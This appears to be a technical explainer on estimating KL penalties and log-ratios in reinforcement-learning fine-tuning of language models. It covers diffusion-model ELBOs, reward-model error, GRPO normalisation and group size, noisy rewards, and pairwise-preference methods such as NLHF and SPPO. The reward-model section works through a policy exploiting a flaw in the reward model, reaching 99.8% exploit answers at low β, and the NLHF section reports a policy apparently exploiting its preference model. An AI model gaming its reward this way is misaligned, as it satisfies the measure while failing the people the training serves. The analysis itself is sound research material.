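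A developer can use the two-response example as a test by setting the reward to zero and β to one, turning off clipping and normalisation, and supplying one A and one B sampled from the older policy, (0.5, 0.5). If the current policy is (0.8, 0.2), a correctly weighted reverse-KL loss has an average gradient of 0.222, while the original GRPO penalty gives 0.638.

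## Diffusion language models, whose likelihoods must be estimated too

The estimators so far assume that the log-ratio of a sampled response is exactly computable, as it is for an ordinary left-to-right language model. A masked diffusion language model does not write in a fixed order. It starts with a response of only mask tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions (often the most confident ones), masks the rest again, and repeats until no masks remain. Many unmasking orders can produce the same response, and its probability is a sum over all of them. If the model reveals one token at a time, a 100-token response has about 10^158 possible orders.

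### A lower bound in place of the likelihood

Developers therefore replace log π(y) with the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which a program can estimate by masking parts of the finished response. For a response of L tokens, the program draws a number l between 1 and L, masks l tokens at random and computes

(L/l) Σ log p(masked token | unmasked tokens),

where the sum runs over the masked tokens. The average over all values of l and all maskings is the ELBO, B(y), which is never above log π(y).

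Suppose a model gives each token of a two-token response a probability of 0.5 when both are masked and 0.8 when the other is visible. Either order of unmasking gives the response a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so log π(y) is −0.916. A single random masking gives an estimate of 2 log 0.5 = −1.386 if it hides both tokens and 2 log 0.8 = −0.446 if it hides one. The average is −0.916, so the ELBO is exact here, but a one-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 0.47.

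The ELBO falls below log π(y) when different unmasking orders give the response different probabilities. If the model unmasks tokens in random order, π(y) is the average probability over the orders, while the ELBO averages the log-probabilities. If one order gave the response a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.1, π(y) would be 0.4 and log π(y) would be −0.916, but the ELBO would be −1.330.

Both this gap and sampling noise can therefore cause errors in a log-ratio computed from ELBOs. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap as negligible for a well-trained model and concentrates on the noise.

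### How noise biases the DPO loss

The DPO loss is −log σ(x), where x = β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)] is the preference score and s(y) is the log-ratio of the policy's likelihood of response y to the reference model's. For a diffusion model, the estimated score x̂ combines four ELBO estimates, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each of the two responses. If the true score is defined with exact ELBOs, x̂ is unbiased, but the estimated loss −log σ(x̂) is biased because log σ is curved.

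Suppose the true score is 1, so the loss should be 0.313, and noise makes the estimate either 3 or −1 with equal probability. The average score is still 1, but the losses are 0.049 and 1.313, which average 0.681. The noise also changes the policy that training converges to. In the running example, where people prefer A to B 73% of the time and β = 0.72, DPO should reach a score of 1 and the policy (0.8, 0.2). With constant noise of ±2, it converges to a score of 1.93, which gives A a probability of 0.94, roughly the same effect as halving β.

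Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the score estimate limits both errors in the loss:

size of the bias ≤ E[√Var(x̂)]

variance from sampling maskings ≤ 4 E[Var(x̂)]/m,

where the averages run over preference pairs and m is the number of pairs in a batch. Both bounds follow from the fact that the slope of log σ never exceeds one. A larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias, which shrinks only if each score becomes more accurate.

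The bounds are loose. In the example, the bias is 0.37 and the bound is 2. The curvature of log σ never exceeds 1/4, which gives another bound of E[Var(x̂)]/8, or 0.5 in the example. This bound is tighter when the noise is small.

### Three ways to reduce the noise

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 with Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), which makes the score less noisy in three ways without biasing it.

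The simplest way to reduce the variance of an ELBO estimate is to average over more maskings, since the variance is proportional to 1/n for n maskings. Zhu and colleagues used eight, so preference training took about eight times as much compute as with one masking, but still less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

VRPO also spreads the maskings over different *timesteps*, which set how much of the response to mask. With n_t timesteps and k maskings at each, the variance is

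V_time/n_t + V_mask/(n_t k),

where V_time comes from the choice of timestep and V_mask from the choice of tokens at a given timestep. For a fixed total n = n_t k, the second term is constant, and the first is smallest when every masking has its own timestep.

Finally, VRPO uses the same timesteps and maskings for the policy and the reference policy. The variance of their difference is

Var(B̂_π) + Var(B̂_ref) − 2 Cov(B̂_π, B̂_ref).

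Masking most of a response makes prediction hard for both models, so if they share the masking, both estimates fall and much of the error cancels in their difference. Suppose the reference policy in the two-token example also gives each token 0.5 when both are masked, but 0.7 when the other is visible. The true log-ratio is log(0.4/0.35) = 0.134. With separate maskings, a one-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 0.58. With a shared masking, the estimate is either 0 or 0.267, and its standard deviation is 0.13. Zhu and colleagues call sharing the masking antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to feedback that rates single responses as good or bad.

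The table shows the results when Zhu and colleagues varied each remedy. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard tests responses to difficult user requests.

| Timesteps × maskings | Shared | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
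| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Without sharing, the variance of the score rose about a thousandfold, yet GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points and Arena-Hard rose by 1.7. The damage was probably limited because the score sets only the weight of each pair in the DPO gradient, and that weight lies between 0 and 1. The direction of the update comes from the policy's own ELBOs, which sharing does not make less noisy. A score with a standard deviation of 47 pushes the weight to nearly 0 or 1 at random, so training skips about half the pairs and counts the rest in full. This wastes data and stops the updates from shrinking as the policy fits a pair, but the updates still favour the preferred responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more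 varied maskings may help on some tasks.

The final model came from one pass over 350,000 preference pairs with β = 0.2. Compared with the original LLaDA, GSM8K rose from 78.6 to 83.3, HumanEval from 49.4 to 52.4, Arena-Hard from 10.0 to 14.3, and the instruction-following test IFEval from 62.2 to 66.2. Scores on competition mathematics barely changed (42.2 to 42.6), and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 37.0 to 35.7. Much of the improvement comes from preference training itself. Going from one masking to eight accounts for 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K, but only 0.8 of the 4.3 gained on Arena-Hard.

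Choosing the timesteps in advance can reduce the computation needed. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Rojas, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the ELBO's variance comes from random timesteps, and that the loss changes smoothly with the share of masked tokens. The ELBO is the area under this curve, so they evaluate it at a few fixed points with standard numerical integration. Two or three points gave most of the benefit, whereas earlier work had needed up to 128 random samples for a reliable estimate. Fixed points can introduce a small bias because they approximate the area. In the two-token example, one masking of each size gives exactly −0.916.

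### k1, k2 and k3 with noisy likelihoods

Reinforcement learning on a diffusion model also needs log-ratios for its KL penalty. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole response as one choice and replace its log-probability with the ELBO. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles with k1, k2 or k3 as the loss:

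- With k2, the reward rose steadily and ended highest.
- With k3, the reward stayed low, while the KL estimate and the gradient had rare but extreme spikes.
- With k1, the reward rose at first, then fluctuated violently and collapsed to zero. The KL estimate became strongly negative and the gradient kept growing.

The spikes come from the exponential in k3. If ŝ is the estimated log-ratio, k3 is exp(−ŝ) − 1 + ŝ and k2 is ½ŝ². Suppose a response's true log-ratio is zero, so both estimates should be zero, but ŝ has normally distributed noise.

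| Variance of ŝ | Mean of k2 | Standard deviation of k2 | Mean of k3 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 54 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 89 | about 8,100 |

Noise of this size is realistic. Even with eight shared maskings, the score variance in LLaDA 1.5 is 1.0, which at β = 0.2 corresponds to a variance of about 12.5 for each response's log-ratio.

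The gradient has the same problem. With a noise variance of 4, an estimate three standard deviations too low gives ŝ = −6, which multiplies the response's gradient by −6 for k2 and by −402 for k3. If the noise in ŝ is independent of the noise in the gradient, it multiplies the average k3 gradient by exp(Var(ŝ)/2), or 7.4. The strength of the penalty then depends on how many maskings the developer has the compute to sample.

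k1 as loss has no average effect when likelihoods are exact, but it can do harm when they are ELBOs. Write the ELBO as log π(y) − D(y), where D(y) is the gap. On the policy's own responses, only the gap contributes to the average gradient of k1, which is −E[∇D(y)]. Minimising k1 therefore widens the gap, which lowers the measured KL without moving the policy closer to the reference policy. The measured value can even become negative, because its average is

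KL(π‖π_ref) − E[D_π(y)] + E[D_ref(y)].

Ou and colleagues also made eight updates per batch, and unweighted k1 on older responses pushes the policy away from the model that generated them. Either effect could explain the collapse.

With noisy likelihoods, the average of k2 for a given response is ½s² + ½Var(ŝ), and automatic differentiation includes the gradients of both terms. The variance term is probably harmless when both models are evaluated on the same maskings, because it is zero if the models agree on every masking, and reducing it also pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

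k2 alone does not explain the success of Ou and colleagues' method. When they replaced k3 with k2 in diffu-GRPO, an earlier method that works token by token, Sudoku accuracy at 256 tokens went from 24.1% to 23.1%. Their own method reached 84.7%. The exponential matters less token by token, because a single token's log-ratio is usually much smaller than a whole response's.

Ou and colleagues avoid a similar explosion in the importance weight by dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens. For a 256-token response with a log-ratio of 10, this reduces the weight from about 22,000 to 1.04. The same division might have stabilised k3, but k3 would then no longer estimate the KL of the response.

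Extra masking samples add relatively little computation in reinforcement learning, because most of the computation goes into generating the responses. Going from one masking sample to four increased training time by 61% in the coding runs. More samples made learning much faster on Sudoku but helped less on Countdown, where rewards are sparser.

### When the lower bound drifts

Sampling more maskings reduces the noise but not the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can widen this gap even if it starts near zero. When a response scores badly, training pushes down its ELBO, which can happen through a wider gap. In the two-token example, changing the probabilities of the two orders from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.1 lowers the ELBO from −0.916 to −1.330, although the model still produces the response 40% of the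 time. Once the gap is large, the ELBO's gradient no longer matches the log-probability's.

Their remedy adds a term that raises the ELBO of the policy's own responses. Apart from its weight, this term is k1 used as a loss with the sign reversed, so it narrows the gap on average. Jiang and colleagues report more stable training and higher rewards on mathematics and planning tasks. Zhu and colleagues may still be right to neglect the gap in LLaDA 1.5, which was trained for a single pass over its data at a low learning rate. Ou and colleagues trained on Sudoku for 10,000 steps, which gives the gap much more time to grow.

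The way the model generates text causes another mismatch. The ELBO corresponds to unmasking in random order, whereas the usual samplers keep the most confident predictions first. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, avoid likelihood ratios for whole responses altogether. They mask a response y to get y′ and minimise

[log(p(y | y′)/p_old(y | y′)) − ψA]² + β[log(p(y | y′)/p_ref(y | y′))]²,

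where A is the response's advantage and ψ sets the strength of the reward. This is a regression loss like those that replace the sampled KL penalty in ordinary models. Its penalty is twice k2, applied to each masked input separately, so the program does not need an accurate average over maskings before squaring. The loss leaves out a normalising constant like log Z. An optional step, which subtracts each token's average log-probability over the vocabulary, is meant to remove that constant properly.

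The table compares average accuracy with that of Ou and colleagues' method.

| Model and task | Ou and colleagues | GDSD | GDSD with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Sudoku | 71.8% | 81.3% | 91.4% |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 66.8% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 86.0% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 81.0% | 83.1% | 80.4% |

On Dream-7B, centring accounts for half or more of the gain, so avoiding the ELBO ratio is only part of the explanation.

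Another option is to compute the probability of the sequence of unmasking steps, which requires the probability of choosing each position as well as each token. The usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions has no useful gradient, so *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws positions at random, favouring those where the model is more confident. The log-ratio of the whole sequence is then exact. Its average is at least as large as the KL between responses, because it also includes differences in the order of unmasking. This method takes a lot of compute, because training needs a separate pass through the model for every unmasking step, and Ou and colleagues put the typical number of steps at 50 to 1,000.

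*DARE* (2026) compares several of these training methods in one framework. It found that ELBO-based methods were more prone to sudden collapse, especially with few maskings. But some remained competitive in final performance, so it recommends developing more precise ELBO-based methods.

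## How reward-model scores interact with the KL estimate

The earlier comparisons of KL estimators treated the reward of a response as known, but a learned reward model only approximates it. The model's score for a response y is r(y) + e(y), where r(y) is the true reward and e(y) is the model's error. The error changes which policy is optimal, and the spread of the scores changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy.

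### Sampling noise and systematic error

Sampling more responses reduces the noise in the estimates used in training, but not the systematic error e(y), because a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time.

Systematic error in the reward model has a larger effect on the optimal policy when β is smaller. With a reverse KL penalty, that policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp([r(y) + e(y)]/β), where r(y) is the true reward and e(y) is the reward model's error. Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

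Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 50% of the time, a poor answer 49% of the time and a worthless answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model 1% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model's scores are 1, 0 and 2. The table shows the optimal policy under the reverse KL. The last column shows how often the optimal policy under the forward KL gives the exploiting answer.

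| β | Exploit | Average score | Average true reward | Exploit, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.002 | 93% |

As β falls, the reward-model score keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. At β = 0.25, averaging over 10,000 responses instead of 100 reduces the standard error of the mean score from about 0.05 to 0.005, but does not change the gap of 1.04 between the score and the true reward.

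As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity under the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. The average error e therefore grows whenever higher-scoring responses tend to have larger errors. Because the score is the true reward r plus e, the average true reward changes at the rate Var(r) + Cov(r, e). It starts to fall once Cov(r, e) is negative and larger in magnitude than Var(r).

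Using k3 as the loss, which follows the forward KL, raises the exploit's share at β = 0.5 from 12% to 63%. An error in the measured KL can also raise the exploit's share if the developer adjusts β to meet a KL target. In the example, the reverse KL is 0.47 at β = 0.5 and 1.98 at β = 0.25. If clipping made the estimate too low, the controller would reduce β and move the policy towards the exploit.

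### Why nearly equal scores slow learning

Training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute this to low variance in the reward model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

The gradient of the expected score is the covariance between the scores and ∇log π(y). Its size is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square size of ∇log π(y). With a KL penalty, the same bound holds with the score replaced by the score minus β times the log-ratio. This difference is constant at the optimum, so the gradient is zero there, as it should be. But at the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the gradient is also close to zero if the scores are nearly equal, even if the policy is far from optimal.

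In the running example, a policy that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has a gradient of 0.25 if the scores for A and B are 3 and 2. If the scores are 2.01 and 2.00, the gradient is only 0.0025, although the ranking is the same. Lowering β does not increase the gradient at the starting policy, because the KL gradient is zero there.

Razin and colleagues prove that when the scores have low variance, learning stays slow after the first step. Let V be the initial variance of the scores, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The constant depends on β, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, which stops the gradient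 from growing quickly. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the slowness comes from the objective rather than from sampling noise.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. For policies that can set each response's probability separately, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a high score for a response the policy almost never gives adds little reward variance.

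They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a leave-one-out baseline, two responses per prompt and β = 0.05. They treated ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward, and trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and the dataset's responses. They also made a compressed version of the true reward by shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half the prompts. The table shows some of these models, with their scores normalised to a common overall scale.

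| Source of scores | Variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and it sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors.

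After one epoch, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training score and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation with true reward was only 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward in both cases (0.94 and 0.89), though each correlation is based on only a handful of reward models. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL.

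The compressed reward model lowers the reward variance and also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. Shrinking the scores a thousandfold at a fixed β has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 1,000, so on half the prompts the optimal policy stays much closer to the reference policy. The stronger relative penalty probably explains little of the slow start, because the KL gradient is close to zero at that stage. Razin and colleagues also report that other values of β did not noticeably change the trends.

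Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem, because it also amplifies the sampling noise. Razin and colleagues saw no change in the trends when they tried it. GRPO rescales scores in a similar way, but separately for each prompt.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Write σ for the standard deviation of a group's scores. With KL as loss, GRPO's average update is

(1/σ) [∇E[score] − βσ ∇KL],

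treating σ as fixed. Relative to the original scores, the penalty therefore has a weight of βσ. With β = 0.04 and σ = 0.1, the effective weight is 0.004. Suppose one response scores 0.1 higher than another. A weight of 0.04 would multiply its odds by 12 at the reverse-KL optimum, while a weight of 0.004 multiplies them by about 70 billion.

If the KL estimate is inside the reward, the code divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so their ratio stays at β. Liu and colleagues also list methods that divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The table gives the effective weight in each case.

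| Scaling of the scores | KL as loss | KL in reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | β | β |
| Group's standard deviation | βσ, different for each prompt | β |
| Batch's standard deviation | βσ, the same across the batch | β |

Group normalisation removes the difference between a large score gap and a small one. In a group that contains only A and B, scores of 3 and 2 give the same advantages as scores of 2.01 and 2.00. This counteracts the flat gradients that Razin and colleagues describe, but a gap of 0.01 may be only error in the reward model. With KL as loss, the penalty is also weakest relative to the scores on prompts where the responses' scores differ least.

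### Random noise in the scores

Some scoring methods add random noise, for example when a judge samples its verdict. Suppose the noise is independent of the response and has standard deviation τ, while the noise-free scores have standard deviation σ₀. The noise does not change the average of the scores minus their mean, but it raises the group's standard deviation to about

σ = √(σ₀² + τ²).

Dividing by σ instead of the smaller σ₀ multiplies the average reward gradient by σ₀/σ. A separate KL loss does not shrink, so the KL penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward. The table uses β = 0.04 and σ₀ = 0.1.

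| Noise τ | σ | Reward gradient kept | Effective weight of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 71% | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 32% | 0.013 |

Sampling more responses does not undo this change, because σ converges to its inflated value. Averaging several scores for each response does help, because it reduces τ. Without the division by σ, the noise would make the gradient more variable but would not change the effective β.

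The KL estimate can act as noise in the same way when it is inside the reward. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 2.5 and β = 0.04, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the scores in the example. If the two were uncorrelated, normalisation would shrink both to 71% of their size. β would still set their relative weight, but the policy would learn more slowly.

### The baseline and the group size

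The leave-one-out baseline keeps the gradient unbiased, but dividing by the group's standard deviation σ biases it, because σ depends on the response itself. The bias varies with group size. In the running example, with π = (0.8, 0.2) and scores of 3 and 2, the true gradient is 0.16 and the true standard deviation is 0.4, so one would expect a normalised gradient of 0.4. The table shows what GRPO gives on average.

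| Responses per prompt | Average normalised gradient | Effective weight of a separate KL loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 | β |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.60β |
| 8 | 0.337 | 0.47β |
| Very many | 0.400 | 0.40β |

In small groups, all the responses often receive the same reward. The group then provides no reward signal, but the KL loss still applies, so a developer who changes the group size may need to retune β.

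Larger groups also give a better baseline, but they leave fewer prompts in a batch of fixed size. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed this trade-off by writing the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of responses to a prompt:

½[score(y_i) − score(y_j)] [∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)].

Statisticians call an average of this kind a *U-statistic*, and standard results give its variance. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, later refined the result. For B prompts with G responses each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

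c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. The c₂ term is the noise that would remain if the baseline were the exact average reward, and the c₃ term is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. For the running example, c₂ = 0.0576 and c₃ = 0.0512. Estimating the baseline increases the variance by 89% with two responses and by 13% with eight. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' measurements on arithmetic problems, where the error at G = 8 was already close to the error with an exact baseline.

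If the total number of responses BG is fixed, the error is smallest at

G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

Gong and colleagues estimated this ratio partway through training on five tasks. The group sizes below follow from their estimates.

| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best group size |
|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7.0 | 4 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 |
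| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507 | 24 |

The exact group size matters little near the optimum. On GSM8K, the formula gives an error 4% above the minimum with 8 responses and 10% above with 64, but 73% above with 2. Random noise in the scores raises c₂ and c₃ but not c₁, so the optimal group size is larger when scores are noisier. Changing the group size cannot correct a systematic error in the reward model, because that error changes the gradient that the formula takes as its target.

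Gong and colleagues leave out the KL penalty and the division by σ. Their formula should still hold for k1 in reward without normalisation, if the score minus β times the log-ratio replaces the score. It does not cover the bias from σ in the table above.

Training results support the formula only loosely. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 32 responses per prompt usually gave the highest accuracy, but most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. Gong and colleagues re-estimated the best group size during training, which added 7–10% to the training time. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks, while fixed sizes of 16, 32 and 64 averaged 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%. Because 32 scored lower than both 16 and 64, chance differences between runs are probably larger than the 0.6-point gain over the best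 fixed size, 64.

### Training on flipped rewards

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO with noisy rewards by randomly flipping a share of the right-or-wrong rewards during training on mathematics problems. GRPO learned more slowly than the paper's modified method when 10% of rewards were flipped, and showed no meaningful learning in the first 100 steps when 20% were flipped.

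Normalisation probably contributes to this failure. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. Flipping 20% of the rewards makes at least one answer look correct in 83% of such groups. All eight advantages should be zero, but if exactly one answer looks correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, the same values as if that answer were really correct.

Shen and colleagues multiply each group's advantages by the estimated correlation between the observed and true rewards. If q is the observed share of correct answers and p is the assumed flip rate, the estimated true share is t = (q − p)/(1 − 2p), and the weight is

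(1 − 2p) √(t(1 − t)) / √(q(1 − q)).

For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the weight is 0.80 with four apparent successes, 0.72 with two and 0.42 with one. At p = 0.15, a group with a single success or a single failure gets no weight. The method kept learning with 20% of the rewards flipped. Without added noise, it raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.5% to 56.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both figures average each method's three best checkpoints, which probably inflates them.

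For scalar scores with independent noise, the same correlation is σ₀/σ. Normalisation has already shrunk the reward gradient by this factor, so applying the weight shrinks it again. Shen and colleagues' training objective has no KL penalty, but a developer who added one as a separate loss would have to lower β to keep the same balance.

This kind of reweighting assumes that errors are random. But a reward model that overrates long answers does so consistently, and its scores may vary widely within a group, in which case the method would not reduce their weight.

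## How judges and pairwise preferences add sampling error

A reward model scores each response on its own. Many developers instead ask which of two responses is better, and the answer comes from a person, a trained preference model or a judge (a language model prompted to compare responses). The reward of a response y is then its win rate, as in IPO,

g(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)],

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that y wins against an opponent y′. The average runs over opponents from a chosen policy, often the reference policy or the current one. A single verdict records only a win or a loss, so training code has to estimate P as well as the average over opponents.

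### Opponents and verdicts

Suppose the code samples K opponents for y and collects m independent verdicts on each pair. The share of verdicts that y wins is an unbiased estimate of g(y). For a given opponent, the average of m verdicts has variance P(1 − P)/m. The spread of P between opponents adds to this, and averaging over K opponents divides both by K:

variance = Var(P)/K + E[P(1 − P)]/(Km).

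The two numerators always add up to g(1 − g), the variance of one verdict against one random opponent. For a win rate of 0.8, that is 0.16. The table shows three ways for a response to reach that win rate, and the variance from eight verdicts in each case.

| Win probability against each opponent | Opponent spread | Verdict noise | 8 opponents, 1 verdict each | 2 opponents, 4 verdicts each | 1 opponent, 8 verdicts |
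|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 for half, 0.6 for half | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| 1 for 80%, 0 for 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

For a fixed number of verdicts, new opponents are never worse than repeated verdicts. Repeats make sense only when opponents are expensive. If generating an opponent costs c times as much as a verdict, the best number of verdicts per opponent is

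m = √(c × E[P(1 − P)]/Var(P)),

which gives m = 3 for the middle row when c = 3.

Methods that sample a group of responses to each prompt can use them as one another's opponents without generating more. Sharing opponents also removes some noise. Suppose one response beats weak opponents with probability 1 and strong ones with probability 0.6, while another beats them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. If both face the same opponents, the difference between their win probabilities is always 0.2, so variation in opponent strength doesn't affect it.

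### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

A win rate depends on the opponents, and preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No single reward can represent such preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, with a KL penalty on each for moving away from the reference policy.

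To estimate the gradient, the code samples y from the current policy and y′ from an opponent policy, and computes

∇log π(y) [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The last term uses the k1 estimator in the reward, so on freshly sampled responses the estimate has the correct gradient for the KL over the whole response. For long responses, Munos and colleagues suggest the cumulative form, which has a separate KL term for each token.

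The baseline of ½ is the probability that a response beats an identical one. When the policy plays against itself, ½ is also its exact average win rate, so training needs no value function. The baseline is less effective against a weak opponent. If the policy wins 94% of comparisons, subtracting ½ from raw verdicts leaves multipliers of ½ and −½, with an average square of 0.25. A baseline of 0.94 would reduce this to 0.056.

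If the opponent shares parameters with the policy, the opponent must stay fixed when the gradient is computed. Differentiating with respect to both players would give zero, because a policy always beats itself exactly half the time and the two KL penalties cancel.

### Preference models and raw verdicts

A learned preference model can supply P(y ≻ y′) as a probability, which removes the noise from sampling a verdict but not the variance from sampling the opponent y′. Alternatively, a single human verdict of 1 or 0 can replace P. Munos and colleagues note that raw verdicts avoid the bias of an imperfect preference model but require people to compare the responses as soon as the policy has generated them.

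The running example shows the trade-off when the policy (0.8, 0.2) plays against itself. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, and identical responses count as ties. Without the KL penalty, the true gradient is 0.037.

| Source of P | Average gradient | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 0.037 | 0.0258 |
| Exact probability, 73% | 0.037 | 0.0044 |
| Preference model with an error, 63% | 0.021 | 0.0014 |

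An exact preference model would cut the variance almost sixfold. The flawed model has even lower variance, but raw verdicts give a lower mean squared error with 96 or more samples.

Munos and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. At its best, it matched human judgements about 78% of the time, while a reward model of the same size reached about 76%. They also argue that a preference model should depend less on which policy generated its training data, because it takes both responses as input, whereas a reward model implicitly compares a response with those it was trained on.

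Summarisation policies were trained for 10,000 steps against different opponents. Each opponent was a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, made by averaging their log-probabilities at every token. PaLM 2, acting as the judge, then compared the trained policies with the reference policy and with a policy trained by ordinary RLHF.

| Reference policy's weight in the opponent | Win rate against reference policy | Win rate against RLHF policy |
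|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only against the reference policy performed worst, even against the reference policy itself. Munos and colleagues suspect that the trained policy exploited the preference model. Each win rate comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 points, which covers only the error from sampling comparisons. The uneven results between weights of 0.125 and 0.375 suggest that training runs vary by more than this margin. The comparison with RLHF also involves a different learned model and a different β, and Munos and colleagues do not present it as evidence that their method is superior.

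### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the win rate as a regression target instead. Their method, SPPO, trains in rounds. In each round it samples five responses per prompt from the current policy π_t, compares them all with a small preference model called PairRM, and keeps the best and the worst. It then minimises

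[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (ĝ(y) − ½)/β]²,

where ĝ(y) is the estimated win rate. The policy from the previous round replaces the fixed reference policy, and ½ stands in for β log Z.

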